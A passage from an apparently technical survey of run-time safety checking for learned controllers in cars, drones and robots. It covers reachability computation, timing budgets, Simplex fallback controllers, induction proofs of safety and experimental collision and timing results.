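An engineer can also run the tool offline and store only its results on the vehicle. For example, CORA could compute how far a car with a given steering controller can stray from a planned manoeuvre, and the vehicle's computer would only have to move the stored sets to the car's current position and compare them with the obstacles. A computation of 152 s would then not delay the run-time check. CORA's backward reachability function could also help prepare a terminal safe set, and its conformance functions can adjust the disturbance bounds to recorded measurements.

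The stored sets are valid only for the starting states, disturbance bounds and controller that the engineer assumed. The online program has to confirm in every control period that they cover the current situation. Errors caused by a bug in the tool would also end up in the stored sets, even though the tool never runs on the vehicle.

In return, there is time to verify the results independently, for example with the slow proof checker of Qian and Platzer.

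Another option is to prove a formula in advance and evaluate only the formula at run time. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019) does this with a condition that describes all decisions known to be safe. Only this condition and the fallback are critical to safety. If a reachability library replaces the formula, the library and the MATLAB or Julia system that runs it become critical too.

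### Rounding, bugs and verified code

A computer normally stores numbers to about 16 significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. A bound that should lie exactly on the edge of the reachable set can therefore end up slightly inside it. Rigorous software rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Geretti and colleagues say that Ariadne controls the rounding in all its operations, and DynIbex, another tool in the competition, also accounts for rounding errors. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic for its bounds. Geretti and colleagues mention no such measure for CORA.

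Rounding by itself is unlikely to endanger a car. At a distance of ten metres, one rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁵ m, and a million of them in the same direction would add up to a nanometre. Enlarging each obstacle by a millimetre would more than cover this error, unless the plant is very unstable.

Programming errors can be larger than rounding errors. The faulty JuliaReach bound that Qian and Platzer found was off by more than ten billion times the rounding error of a single operation, so rounding was probably not the cause. A margin chosen for rounding errors may not cover a bug of unknown size, such as the wrong division in JuliaReach's documentation.

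The *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) describes the competition's independent evaluation, in which participants submit each tool with everything it needs to run and the organisers execute it on common hardware. This shows that other people can reproduce a result, but not that the result is correct, because a program with a bug will reproduce the same wrong enclosure.

A theorem prover provides stronger evidence because it justifies each step by a rule of logic. KeYmaera X can now certify Taylor models this way, but it is far too slow for a control loop, and its developers call the feature an early preview. For the coupled oscillators, they fixed an uncertain parameter and shortened the horizon from 7 time units to 0.1, and the proof still took 54 million steps and 6 s. For the enzyme model, they covered 0.1 of the required 20 time units in about 13 s.

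Proof software has bugs as well. While moving KeYmaera X to a new version of its programming language, its developers introduced an error that affected the car benchmark. The proof succeeded, but a final comparison showed that the proved statement differed from the original, so the developers reported no result for that benchmark.

Developers can also verify the reachability program itself, so that each result doesn't need a separate proof. Fabian Immler used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify a differential equation solver. None of the three packages comes with such a proof.

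Simulation is an easier way to look for bugs. Every possible path of the plant has to stay inside the flowpipe, so if even one simulated path clearly leaves it, the program or its settings contain an error. Xie and Alanwar tested all their certified results against large numbers of random simulations and found no violations. A team could run the same test overnight on the flowpipes a vehicle recorded that day, concentrating on paths that start at the corners of the starting set, where an enclosure that is too small is most likely to show.

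## Finishing before the deadline

A run-time check has a horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts, and a computation budget, which is how long the prediction may take to compute. On the model race car of Musau and colleagues, these are 1 s and 25 ms. The plant largely determines the horizon, because the flowpipe has to extend until the fallback has brought the plant to rest or into the terminal safe set. The budget is what remains of the control period after the computer has read the sensors, run the network and sent the command. A faster computer makes it easier to stay within the budget but doesn't reduce the time the car needs to brake.

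Engineers would have trouble choosing one level of detail that suits every check. A coarse flowpipe is good enough on an empty road but causes false alarms beside an obstacle, and one fine enough to avoid them may take too long to compute.

### Refining the flowpipe while time remains

The algorithm that Bak, Johnson and colleagues developed for Simplex systems quickly computes a coarse flowpipe made of boxes, then recomputes the whole flowpipe with steps half as long, and keeps halving the steps until the allotted time runs out. It is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it has a usable result early and improves it for as long as it runs.

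*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes the individual steps of mixed face lifting, a method that moves each face of a box separately. The engineer supplies a function that takes any box and returns bounds on how fast each state variable can change inside it.

1. For each face, the program estimates how far the face can move during the desired time step. This distance is the width of a thin slab next to the face.

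2. States inside the slab may move faster than those on the face, so the program evaluates the bounds again over the whole slab. If the estimated width has doubled, or if a face that seemed to move inwards can move outwards, the program builds a new slab and repeats the test.

3. It calculates when the first face could leave its slab, advances all faces to that time, and starts the next step from the new box.

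The rebuilding always ends, because a bounded rate can only double a finite number of times. Each step also covers at least half the desired time, so a pass that should take ten steps takes at most twenty.

The car coasting toward the wall shows the effect of the halving. It coasts for 0.1 s and then brakes, with a disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s². It stops at 11.78 m at most, short of the wall at 12 m. During each step, face lifting moves the front edge of the box at the highest speed in the box. While the car brakes, this is the speed at the start of the step, so the box gets ahead of the car.

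| Step | Number of steps | Stops by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 23 | 12.29 m | touches the wall |
| 0.05 s | 45 | 12.03 m | touches the wall |
| 0.025 s | 89 | 11.91 m | clear |

Each pass takes twice as many steps as the one before and halves the excess, from 51 cm to 25 cm and then 13 cm. For this car, the excess would approach zero as the steps got shorter. Shorter steps also help on a plant that rotates the set, but the wrapping effect remains. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls errors poorly over long horizons.

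Before each new pass, Musau and colleagues' program estimates that the pass will take twice as long as the last one, adds a margin, and stops if the total exceeds the remaining time. A new pass takes about as long as all earlier passes together, so the program typically stops after using between half and all of its time budget.

Recomputing the whole flowpipe is simple but repeats work where the plant is far from any obstacle. Shortening only the steps that fail the safety test, as Bjørn and colleagues do for linear plants, would avoid this. But the number of steps would then depend on the obstacles, which would make the computing time harder to predict.

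### Complete and interrupted passes

Every complete pass produces a flowpipe that contains the reachable set up to the horizon, even if the pass uses coarse steps. The program can therefore accept an action as soon as the flowpipe from one complete pass avoids the unsafe set. If a later pass runs out of time, the earlier proof is still valid.

An interrupted pass covers only the beginning of the horizon. Suppose the program had to stop the last pass in the example after computing only the first second of braking. The front edge of the flowpipe would be at 8.9 m, well short of the wall, but the car would still be moving at about 5 m/s. If the program accepted the action because the flowpipe had not yet reached the wall, the car could still crash.

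In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, an earlier paper on the same race car, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues therefore require the program to complete a pass before it issues a verdict. The program tests each box as soon as it has computed it, so it doesn't have to store the flowpipe. If a box touches an obstacle, the pass can no longer prove the action safe, so the program abandons it at once and restarts with half the step.

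The pseudocode in the later paper keeps refining the flowpipe even after a pass has shown the action to be safe. Stopping after that pass would give the same guarantee and leave more time for other tasks. It would also avoid many late results, because the program would need the rest of its allotted time only for actions that the coarse passes cannot show to be safe.

### Allowing for the time the computation takes

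At 10 m/s, a car travels half a metre in 50 ms. If the program takes 50 ms and starts its flowpipe at the measured position, it checks the action from half a metre behind where the car would begin it. In the example, the program would find coasting safe because the car stops by 11.78 m. With the 50 ms delay, however, the car might not stop until 12.31 m. The program would have accepted an unsafe action even though it computed every enclosure correctly.

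To prevent this, the program reserves a fixed time for the computation and first predicts where the plant will be when that time is over. An earlier check has already determined which action the plant will be applying until then. If the car is coasting during the reserved 50 ms, its position changes from 0 ± 0.1 m to 0.5 ± 0.105 m and its speed from 10 ± 0.1 m/s to 10 ± 0.11 m/s. The set moves 0.5 m but hardly grows. The program starts the check from this predicted set and correctly rejects coasting.

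The reserved time also has to include the age of the measurement. The race car's laser scanner and its odometry, which estimates the car's motion, each deliver 40 readings a second, so a reading can be 25 ms old when the program uses it. If the program finishes early, it should wait until the reserved time ends before applying the action, because the check covered only an action that starts at that moment. If the start time can vary by 2 ms, a car at 10 m/s may be 2 cm further forward or back, and the program has to enlarge the starting set to cover this.

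A result that arrives after the deadline must count as a rejection. The system then applies the stored fallback, which the previous check verified for this moment. A late acceptance cannot be used in the next period either, because it refers to an action that should already have begun. It is safest to make the fallback the default, so that the part of the system that sends commands applies it unless an acceptance arrives in time. The fallback then also takes over if the checking program crashes.

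With an anytime algorithm, a timer could stop the current pass at the deadline, and the program could use the result of the passes it had completed. It would have to reject an action for lateness only if it had not completed the first pass.

### Observed times and guaranteed times

Musau and colleagues measured how well their program kept to its time budget. They ran the simulations on a laptop with a six-core processor, and the physical car carried a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. In the table, the longest time is how long the slowest check took in each one-minute run, averaged over the runs. A check is late if it exceeds its time budget.

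| Computer | Car's speed | Budget | Mean time | Longest time | Passes per check | Late checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 7.0 ms | 10.7 ms | 4.0 | 0.13% |
| Laptop | 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 15.4 ms | 28.5 ms | 5.1 | 2.62% |
| Laptop | 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 4.1 | 0.27% |
| Laptop | 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 5.1 | 2.83% |
| Jetson | 0.5 m/s | 10 ms | 5.1 ms | 10.9 ms | 5.4 | 0.58% |
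| Jetson | 0.5 m/s | 25 ms | 10.4 ms | 24.4 ms | 7.6 | 0.00% |
| Jetson | 1.0 m/s | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 5.1 | 1.61% |
| Jetson | 1.0 m/s | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 8.7 | 0.03% |

On the laptop, raising the budget from 10 to 25 ms gave the program time for only one more pass. The first pass has ten steps of 0.1 s, and each later pass halves the step size, so the fifth has steps of about 6 ms.

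The Jetson did less work per pass than the laptop, which makes it seem faster. Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, so the flowpipe kept touching the walls and the program abandoned many passes early. It often kept halving the step until it reached the smallest size the program allows for numerical reasons. On the wider simulated track, more passes reached the horizon. This program's checks are therefore slowest in open space, whereas tools that refine their settings until they succeed are slowest near obstacles. An engineer who tests only one kind of situation can miss the worst times.

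At 20 checks a second, a 2.83% rate means about 34 late checks a minute. Most probably did no harm on this car, because the budget was only half of the 50 ms control period and a typical overrun was a few milliseconds. But the late checks on the Jetson averaged 31.6 ms with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms, so a few may have taken nearly the whole period or longer.

None of these figures is a worst-case execution time, the limit that a program never exceeds for any input. Engineers derive this limit by analysing the program's code and the processor. It is at least as long as the longest time they observe, and may be longer. Musau and colleagues give no worst-case time because their program runs under ordinary Linux and the Robot Operating System, a framework that passes messages between a robot's programs. Other tasks can delay the check at any moment, and there are too many possible combinations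 to explore. A real-time operating system, which gives urgent tasks priority, would reduce this problem.

*Runtime (Online) Verification of Autonomous Systems with Real-Time Reachability* (2021), a Vanderbilt University web page, lists worst-case guarantees among the features of the method. The claim is reasonable for the algorithm because it takes a bounded number of steps per pass. The implementation is also a plain C program that avoids recursion and dynamically allocated memory, both of which make running times hard to bound. The guarantee no longer holds if the program runs on a system that can interrupt it for an unknown time.

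Lübke and Schupp (2021) derive a guaranteed limit on running time in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, a short report on work in progress. In their variant of the algorithm, a single factor sets both the precision and the maximum number of iterations. The program can therefore choose a precision at which the computation is certain to finish in the time left, instead of refining until the time is nearly up. The smallest limit they obtained on an Infineon XMC4500, a chip for embedded devices, was 32.861 ms. That is shorter than the race car's control period but longer than its 25 ms budget. Guaranteed times are usually longer than typical ones, and the chip is much simpler than a Jetson. Bak and colleagues had already run the original algorithm on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which they describe as the first real-time demonstration of this kind of reachability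 analysis on embedded hardware.

### Collisions on the race car

The safety results of Musau and colleagues are harder to interpret than their timing results. They tested three controllers in simulation: one that follows a fixed path, a neural network that steers from camera images, and one that steers towards the widest gap. Each controller drove five times at each combination of three speeds and two different numbers of cars on the track. The table shows how many of the 30 runs in each cell ended in a collision.

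| Controller | Obstacles | Collisions without switching | Collisions with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | yes | 26 | 0 |
| Path following | no | 8 | 0 |
| Camera network | yes | 20 | 7 |
| Camera network | no | 21 | 5 |
| Gap following | yes | 3 | 5 |
| Gap following | no | 3 | 5 |

Switching to the fallback reduced the total number of collisions from 81 in 180 runs to 22. With switching, the gap-following controller crashed ten times, all at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of cars. It crashed in every run in that setting, with and without obstacles, although it had never crashed there without switching. The share of its actions that the program classified as safe also fell, from about 88% to 17%.

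The paper doesn't explain this result. The unverified fallback was a cautious version of the same gap-following controller, limited to 0.3 m/s, and it stopped within half a metre of an obstacle. The other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so one of them may have run into the slow car from behind. But the same fallback had no collisions when the gap-following controller drove faster, so this can't be the whole explanation. Ten collisions in ten runs are almost certainly not due to chance, but the smaller differences in the table could be, since each setting had only five runs.

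In their earlier paper, Musau and colleagues tested four learned controllers, two trained by imitation and two by reinforcement learning, on a simulated track with six randomly placed traffic cones. With switching, 93 of 1,440 runs ended in a collision. Of these collisions, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the imitation controllers, which had learned to drive at 1 m/s. A longer horizon eliminated those 53.

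No collisions occurred in 80 runs on the physical track. But the learned controllers were in control only 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the setting, so the result mostly reflects how well the fallback drove on a narrow track without obstacles.

In these physical runs too, the check took about as long for a large network as for a small one. At 0.5 m/s with a 25 ms budget, the mean time was 10.4 ms for the camera network, which has about 1.6 million parameters, and 9.7 ms for a network with 4,685. Running the camera network took so much of the Jetson's computing power that the team moved all the learned controllers to a separate computer. On a vehicle with only one computer, running such a network could leave little time for the check.

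Musau and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the program's values for the car's acceleration, motor and hysteresis constants in more than 6,000 one-minute simulated runs. They added up the areas of all the boxes in a flowpipe, counting overlaps repeatedly, and recorded how often the camera network was controlling the car.

| Uncertainty of the constants | Median area, exact position | Network in charge | Median area, estimated position | Network in charge |
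|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.90 | 80% | 10.15 | 77% |
| 20% | 14.55 | 63% | 23.54 | 58% |
| 40% | 39.39 | 37% | 591.92 | 18% |
| 45% | 47.71 | 38% | 2,443.18 | 2% |

With the car's exact position from the simulator, the area grew sixteenfold. The increase slowed from 68% for the first five percentage points of uncertainty to 21% for the last five, although Musau and colleagues call the growth exponential. When the program had to estimate the car's position from its sensors (the columns on the right), the growth became so steep that the network hardly drove at all.

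A longer time budget would not prevent most of this growth in the boxes. It allows shorter steps, which remove the excess caused by long steps, but a car with uncertain constants can actually reach more states. The larger boxes do not slow the program down, because a box of any size is stored as the same small number of values. Uncertainty therefore causes false alarms and justified rejections without affecting the timing figures.

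### Storing reachable sets in advance

An engineer who stores flowpipes before deployment has to cover every state the plant might be in. The simplest way is to split the state space into cells by dividing the range of every state variable into intervals. The engineer then stores one flowpipe for each combination of cell and possible action. At run time, the program looks up the cells that contain the current state.

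The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bak and colleagues calculate that a grid with 100 intervals for each of 11 variables has 10²² points. Simulating every point would take 317 million years at a microsecond each. In one year, a computer could cover only about 17 intervals per variable, so each interval of an angle would be about 20 degrees wide.

Grids also limit Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a plant can still be kept safe. Mitchell considers it practical for two to four state variables, and Kochdumper and colleagues object that its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

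Symmetries reduce the number of stored sets. For example, the car model with seven state variables, ten intervals for each variable and 25 possible actions needs 250 million flowpipes. The car responds in the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so the engineer can compute every flowpipe for a car at the origin facing along one axis. The program then shifts and rotates the stored flowpipe to the car's real position and heading. This removes three variables and leaves 250,000 flowpipes. A left turn is also the mirror image of a right turn, which halves the number.

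These 125,000 flowpipes take about 92 MB if each has 23 steps and each step is a box of positions stored as four numbers. More accurate shapes need much more memory. Bak and colleagues report that Flow* produced about 300 KB of data per step for a biological model with nine variables. At that rate, the same collection would take more than 800 GB.

A stored flowpipe can be reused for another position or heading only if the disturbance bounds share the plant's symmetries. If the engineer assumes wind only from the west, a flowpipe for a car driving north is wrong for one driving east. Bounds that allow equally strong wind from every direction avoid this problem. The fallback must not depend on the location either, so a stored flowpipe can cover straight braking but not steering towards the nearest hard shoulder.

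Storing a single terminal safe set avoids the grid. Bak and colleagues use an ellipsoid, which takes little memory but usually covers only part of the states the fallback could recover from. In ten dimensions, a ball fills 0.25% of the box around it. For the inverted pendulum, the run-time computation enlarged the usable region by 227%, and their simulations suggest that even a perfect method could have enlarged it by only 247%.

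### Faster programs and parallel hardware

For some plants, a program can find a box containing the reachable states with very little computation. Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, separate the effects that increase each state variable from those that decrease it. A single simulation can then track the box's upper and lower corners together, with the disturbance always at its least favourable value.

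The plant was a pair of drones flying in a vertical plane, with eight state variables in total, so the simulation had 16. A Jetson TX2 computed the reachable set in less than 5 ms and then took under 1 ms to correct the proposed action if necessary, which allowed 100 updates a second. To save time, the program searched for the best moment to return to the safe set mainly near the moment it had found in the previous update. However, the engineer has to find a suitable separation for each plant, and the computed set is still a box, so it is subject to wrapping.

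In *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025) use an anytime algorithm to choose between intermediate goals for a simulated quadcopter. Their program proposes several goals and gives each an equal share of the computing time. It tests the goals closest to the next waypoint first and takes the first one whose flowpipe avoids all obstacles. With five goals, each gets a fifth of the time, so the algorithm can halve its step about two fewer times. The program met its timing constraints on a Jetson Nano, and the quadcopter reached its destination at least 1.7 times as fast as with the best alternative they tested.

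The program is fast partly because it gives up the guarantee that the flowpipe contains everything the quadcopter can do. The quadcopter's network chooses a new action at every step, but the program evaluates the network only at the centre of each box, and states near the edge could lead to different actions. Potteiger and colleagues say that bounding all possible actions would be too slow to do in real time.

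Parallel hardware can help without this sacrifice. It can process different state variables, proposed actions, obstacles or pieces of a split starting set at the same time, but not the steps of one flowpipe, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. An anytime program could also run its coarse and fine passes in parallel on separate cores. The earlier passes together take about as long as the last one, so this would gain roughly one extra halving.

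Shen and Chou's graphics-card computation for six quadrotors took 0.20 s to cover 2 s of flight, ten times faster than real time. But with a control period of 50 ms, the result would still arrive three periods late, and their desktop card needs far more power than a small drone can supply.

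## The fallback controller and why it must be verified first

When a check fails or finishes late, there is no time left to verify anything, so the program must already have verified the stored fallback plan. Only the plan needs this verification, and some designs work with an unverified fallback controller.

### The induction argument

Mehmood and colleagues prove the safety of such a system by induction over the control periods. They call a sequence of commands permanently safe if, for every disturbance in the model, the plant stays out of the unsafe set while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. For the car in front of the wall, the sequence could be about 22 braking commands, the last of which keeps the brakes on.

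The proof shows that the program holds a permanently safe sequence in every control period:

1. The program starts with one. If a group of robots is at rest, zero acceleration will do. For a group of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues start with a plan in which each one circles clockwise forever.
2. When the program accepts a proposed action, it has just verified a new permanently safe sequence that begins with this action. The new sequence replaces the old one.
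3. When it rejects the action, it keeps the old sequence.
4. In both cases, the plant carries out the first command in the sequence, and the program deletes that command unless it is the only one left. The remaining sequence is permanently safe from wherever the plant is now, because the verification covered every disturbance that could have occurred.

The proof uses no property of the learned controller, so a badly trained network cannot invalidate it.

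Mehmood and colleagues also prove the conditions under which the program never intervenes: every proposed action must leave some way to safety, the fallback planner must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the check must accept every safe sequence. A check based on enclosures does not meet the last condition because it sometimes rejects safe sequences.

### What breaks the proof

The car example shows what each assumption contributes. The car travels at about 10 m/s towards a wall 12 m ahead and brakes at 5 ± 0.2 m/s².

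**A safe start.** In the worst case, the car stops 10.73 m from its measured position. If someone switches the program on when the wall is 10 m away, it has no safe plan to store. It will reject every proposal, but even braking may not prevent a crash.

The check depends on a valid model of the car. The program accepts coasting for one period because the car would then stop by 11.78 m. If the brakes are wet and achieve only 4 m/s², a car that starts at exactly 0 m and 10 m/s coasts for a metre and then needs another 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall even though every calculation was correct.

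The stored braking plan is safe only if it starts on time. If a fault delays it by one control period while the car coasts, the car may not stop until 12.83 m.

The plan must end in a safe state. Suppose the program only required a plan that avoids the wall for the next second. Ignoring disturbances and sensor errors, a car 8 m from the wall would pass, because it travels 7.5 m in that second under full braking. But it would still be moving at 5 m/s and would hit the wall about a tenth of a second later.

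The induction fails here because a plan that is safe for one second is safe for only 0.9 s after the first control period and 0.8 s after the next. The program can replace it only by finding another plan that is safe for a full second, and such a plan may not exist. A horizon of more than two seconds would be enough for this car, but only because it comes to rest within that time. An aircraft keeps moving, so no finite horizon is long enough by itself.

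### Proving that a set is safe forever

The terminal safe set solves this problem if the plant can stay in it indefinitely. *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls a set robustly forward invariant if the plant never leaves it once inside, whatever the disturbance.

An engineer can prove this for a box without simulating anything. For example, suppose that a robot's fallback controller steers it back towards a path at 1 m/s for every metre of sideways offset, and that a disturbance pushes it sideways at up to 0.2 m/s:

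x' = −x + w, with w between −0.2 and 0.2

At an offset of 0.2 m, the rate of change is at most −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, so the robot cannot drift further out. The same holds at −0.2 m, so the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 m is invariant. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 m is not invariant, because at 0.1 m the offset can still grow at 0.1 m/s.

With several state variables, the engineer has to check each face of the box against the worst-case values of the other variables and the disturbance. Abate and colleagues do this by separating the effects that increase each variable from those that decrease it. Their method also allows for imprecise sensors that return a box of possible states. If the first such box lies inside the safe set, the plant stays in the safe set even when later boxes extend partly outside it.

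Standstill is simpler. As long as the brakes can hold the car against the disturbance, a car that has stopped stays where it is.

### Recoverable regions and inevitable collisions

The recoverable region contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a region that contains no unsafe states and that the plant never leaves under the fallback controller.

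In a classic Simplex system, engineers compute this region before deployment, so the decision module, which selects a controller, only has to predict one control period ahead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the learned controller. For example, a delivery robot's fallback can stop the robot without completing the delivery.

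The region depends on the fallback, and it is usually smaller than the set of states from which some controller could avoid a crash. At exactly 10 m/s, the car has these possibilities:

| Distance to the wall | What can happen |
|---|---|
| less than 9.62 m | the car hits the wall even if the disturbance helps it brake |
| 9.62 to 10.42 m | the disturbance decides |
| 10.42 to 17.86 m | full braking always works, braking at 3 m/s² may not |
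| more than 17.86 m | braking at 3 m/s² always works |

The first row contains the inevitable collision states. In the second row, a crash is not certain, but no controller can rule it out. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s² to spare the passengers a hard stop, the program must also reject every action that leads into the third row, even though the car could brake hard enough to avoid a crash there.

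According to Mehmood and colleagues, if the plant and its limits are linear, an engineer can derive both the fallback and the switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. No direct method exists for nonlinear plants.

### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | Proof needed in advance | Work in each control period | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking to standstill | a stopped plant stays safe | flowpipe of the action and the braking | the plant must be able to stop |
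| Feedback controller with an invariant set | the set is invariant | flowpipe of one control period | the set may be small |
| Stored command sequence | the final condition can last | flowpipe of each new sequence | no correction of deviations |
| Feedback controller with a flowpipe back to an invariant set | a small set is invariant | flowpipe under the fallback | a long flowpipe in every period |

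Designers can combine these. Braking to standstill, for instance, is often a stored command sequence as well.

Llanes and colleagues use the design in the last row for their two drones. The invariant set they start from is small, but the drones may leave it as long as the fallback could bring them back. In every period, the program computes boxes of the states reachable under the fallback and checks whether the whole box lies inside the set at some moment within the horizon. Because of the set's shape, the program only needs to test the corners of the box, of which there are 256 with eight state variables.

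The fallback may never have to run, because it only serves as proof that a way back exists. The pseudocode tests whether a box arrives in the set, but does not separately test whether earlier boxes touch the unsafe set. A program would need this second test if the way back could lead past an obstacle.

### Verifying a plan instead of a controller

Mehmood and colleagues call their design the Black-Box Simplex Architecture because the checking program treats both controllers as black boxes. The fallback planner can be a neural network or an optimisation routine that sometimes fails, since the program checks each sequence before storing it. They recommend running both controllers on separate hardware so that a crash in either cannot stop the checking program.

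In one simulation, seven robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. At the eleventh step, the planner proposed a sequence that would have sent two robots across each other's paths. The program rejected it, and the stored sequence brought all the robots to safety.

A stored sequence cannot react to deviations, so the enclosures grew with every step when Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty to the robots' measured speeds. With 28 state variables and a disturbance in each of 12 steps, the zonotope had 364 generators, but the program still needed only about 2 ms on a laptop.

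The final condition must be checked as carefully as the flowpipe. Here, each sequence ends with zero acceleration, and the program requires that the straight lines the robots would then follow do not cross. This does not guarantee the required separation of 1.7 units. Suppose one robot moves left at speed 1 and another, 10 units behind it and 1 unit to the side, follows at speed 2. Their parallel lines never cross, but after 10 time units the robots are only 1 unit apart. Robots that spread out from the centre of a circle are unlikely to end up like this, but the proof is valid only if this case is excluded.

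Mehmood and colleagues use a better condition for simulated F-16 aircraft. Each aircraft must be nearly level, and the distance between every pair must have been growing for several seconds. If two aircraft then keep flying straight at constant speed, the distance between them will grow forever.

The fallback planner for these aircraft is a set of neural networks meant for encounters between two aircraft. Without the check, the networks let two of three aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, closer than the 500-foot limit for a near collision. With the check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet.

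These checks are ordinary simulations without disturbances, so a gust could use up the remaining half foot. The simulation runs 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the program makes a decision every two seconds. In that time, a single processor core could simulate all 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead.

### Enlarging the recoverable region during operation

A recoverable region computed offline is often too small, because the enclosures are too large or the engineers did not anticipate where the learned controller would go. Maderbacher and colleagues extend the region while the plant is running.

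In their example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8. It rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each control period, and the known recoverable region is −1 to 2. At x = 2, the advanced controller proposes raising x to 4. The program calculates that from there the fallback would turn x downwards and return it to the known region, so it accepts the action and extends the region to 4.

Later, the controller proposes raising x to 6. The fallback's rules do not cover values above 5, so x would keep rising beyond 8. The program therefore cannot extend the region, and it looks for a repair. It finds that two "down" commands would bring x from 6 back to 4, and adds them to the fallback's rules. Another repair extends the region to 8.

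For a real plant, the program enlarges the new state to a small box before it computes the flowpipe, so the proof also covers neighbouring states. It adds the new sets if they avoid the unsafe set and, within a fixed number of steps, end inside the known region or inside sets it has already computed. Otherwise, it treats the state as unsafe.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on simulated versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The fallback steers to the centre line, turns parallel to the road and stops. On a desktop computer, the first region took about 20 minutes to compute, deciding whether to switch took about 10 ms, and each extension took less than a second.

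A second is too long for most control loops, but the fallback controller can drive while the program works on the proof, and the program can use the result on the next lap. The number of extensions fell after the first lap and levelled off at about 40 per lap.

Over 7.5 laps with added boxes of size 0.25, the program needed 2,945 extensions and the fallback took over 123 times. With boxes of size 1, the program needed only 803 extensions, but the fallback took over 268 times because more of the proofs failed.

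Repairs took much longer. When the fallback could initially stop only near the centre line, ten simulated laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing the repairs in a simulator before deployment.

The car in the model can change its speed instantly, which makes the problem easier than real driving. Stopping is therefore safe almost anywhere on the track, and the experiments do not show how well the method handles braking distances. The advanced controller was a conventional waypoint follower, although the method would treat a neural network in the same way.

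### One or several fallbacks on a mobile robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, tested a Simplex system on a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. They made one neural controller unsafe by stopping its training early, and it strayed up to 2.753 m from the path on a square track. Adding a simple path-following controller as the fallback reduced the largest deviation to 0.936 m.

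The estimate of the recoverable region came from about 1.2 million simulations, not from enclosures. According to these simulations, the robot should have strayed no more than 0.681 m after a switch, but the sharp corners of the square track produced situations that the simulated random paths had not included. The robot stayed within the 1 m limit only because that limit left enough margin.

The fallback also drove the robot most of the time on this track. A fully trained controller averaged 0.730 m/s without the check and 0.492 m/s with it, almost the same as the fallback alone (0.490 m/s). On a gently curving path, the check hardly slowed the robot. The team also ran the system on a real Husky, but published only a video of that test.

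The next study by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), used a custom-built robot with two verified fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The program accepts an action if at least one fallback can recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, it can switch from the slower fallback to the faster one.

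An offline analysis with Taylor models took about 100 minutes for each fallback. It produced a separate recoverable region for each range of path curvature, and the robot's program combines the regions that apply to the path ahead. The decision is therefore fast, taking 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most over 81,749 control periods of 50 ms each.

With two fallbacks, the program could wait a little longer before it intervened. In simulations that used the same equations as the analysis, it switched to a fallback at an average deviation of 0.44 m, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower fallback and 0.39 m with only the faster one. When the program predicted a single control period, the robot stayed within the 1 m limit in all 4,000 runs.

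On the real robot, predicting one period ahead was not nearly enough. The table shows the largest deviation from circular paths when the team deliberately reversed the main controller's steering.

| Prediction | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one period) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
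| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The model leaves out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the real robot responded to the fallback more slowly than the model predicted. Predicting further ahead compensates for this by making the program intervene earlier, but the team had to find the right prediction length by experiment. When the program predicted half a second ahead, the robot broke the limit only when both fallbacks were combined. On one path, this happened after a switch to the faster fallback during a recovery.

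The longer prediction also leaves a gap in the induction argument. The program tests the state the robot would reach after 0.75 s, but the fallback might have to take over after 0.05 s, from a state the program has not tested. This earlier state is usually easier to recover from if the robot is moving away from the path, but it may be harder if the robot is returning to the path. Testing both states would close the gap, at least within the model.

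Finally, the team tested a neural network that had learned from a human driver, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 s. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m. Apart from interventions at the start and end of the track, the fallbacks took over about once per run, for about a second.

### Handing control back

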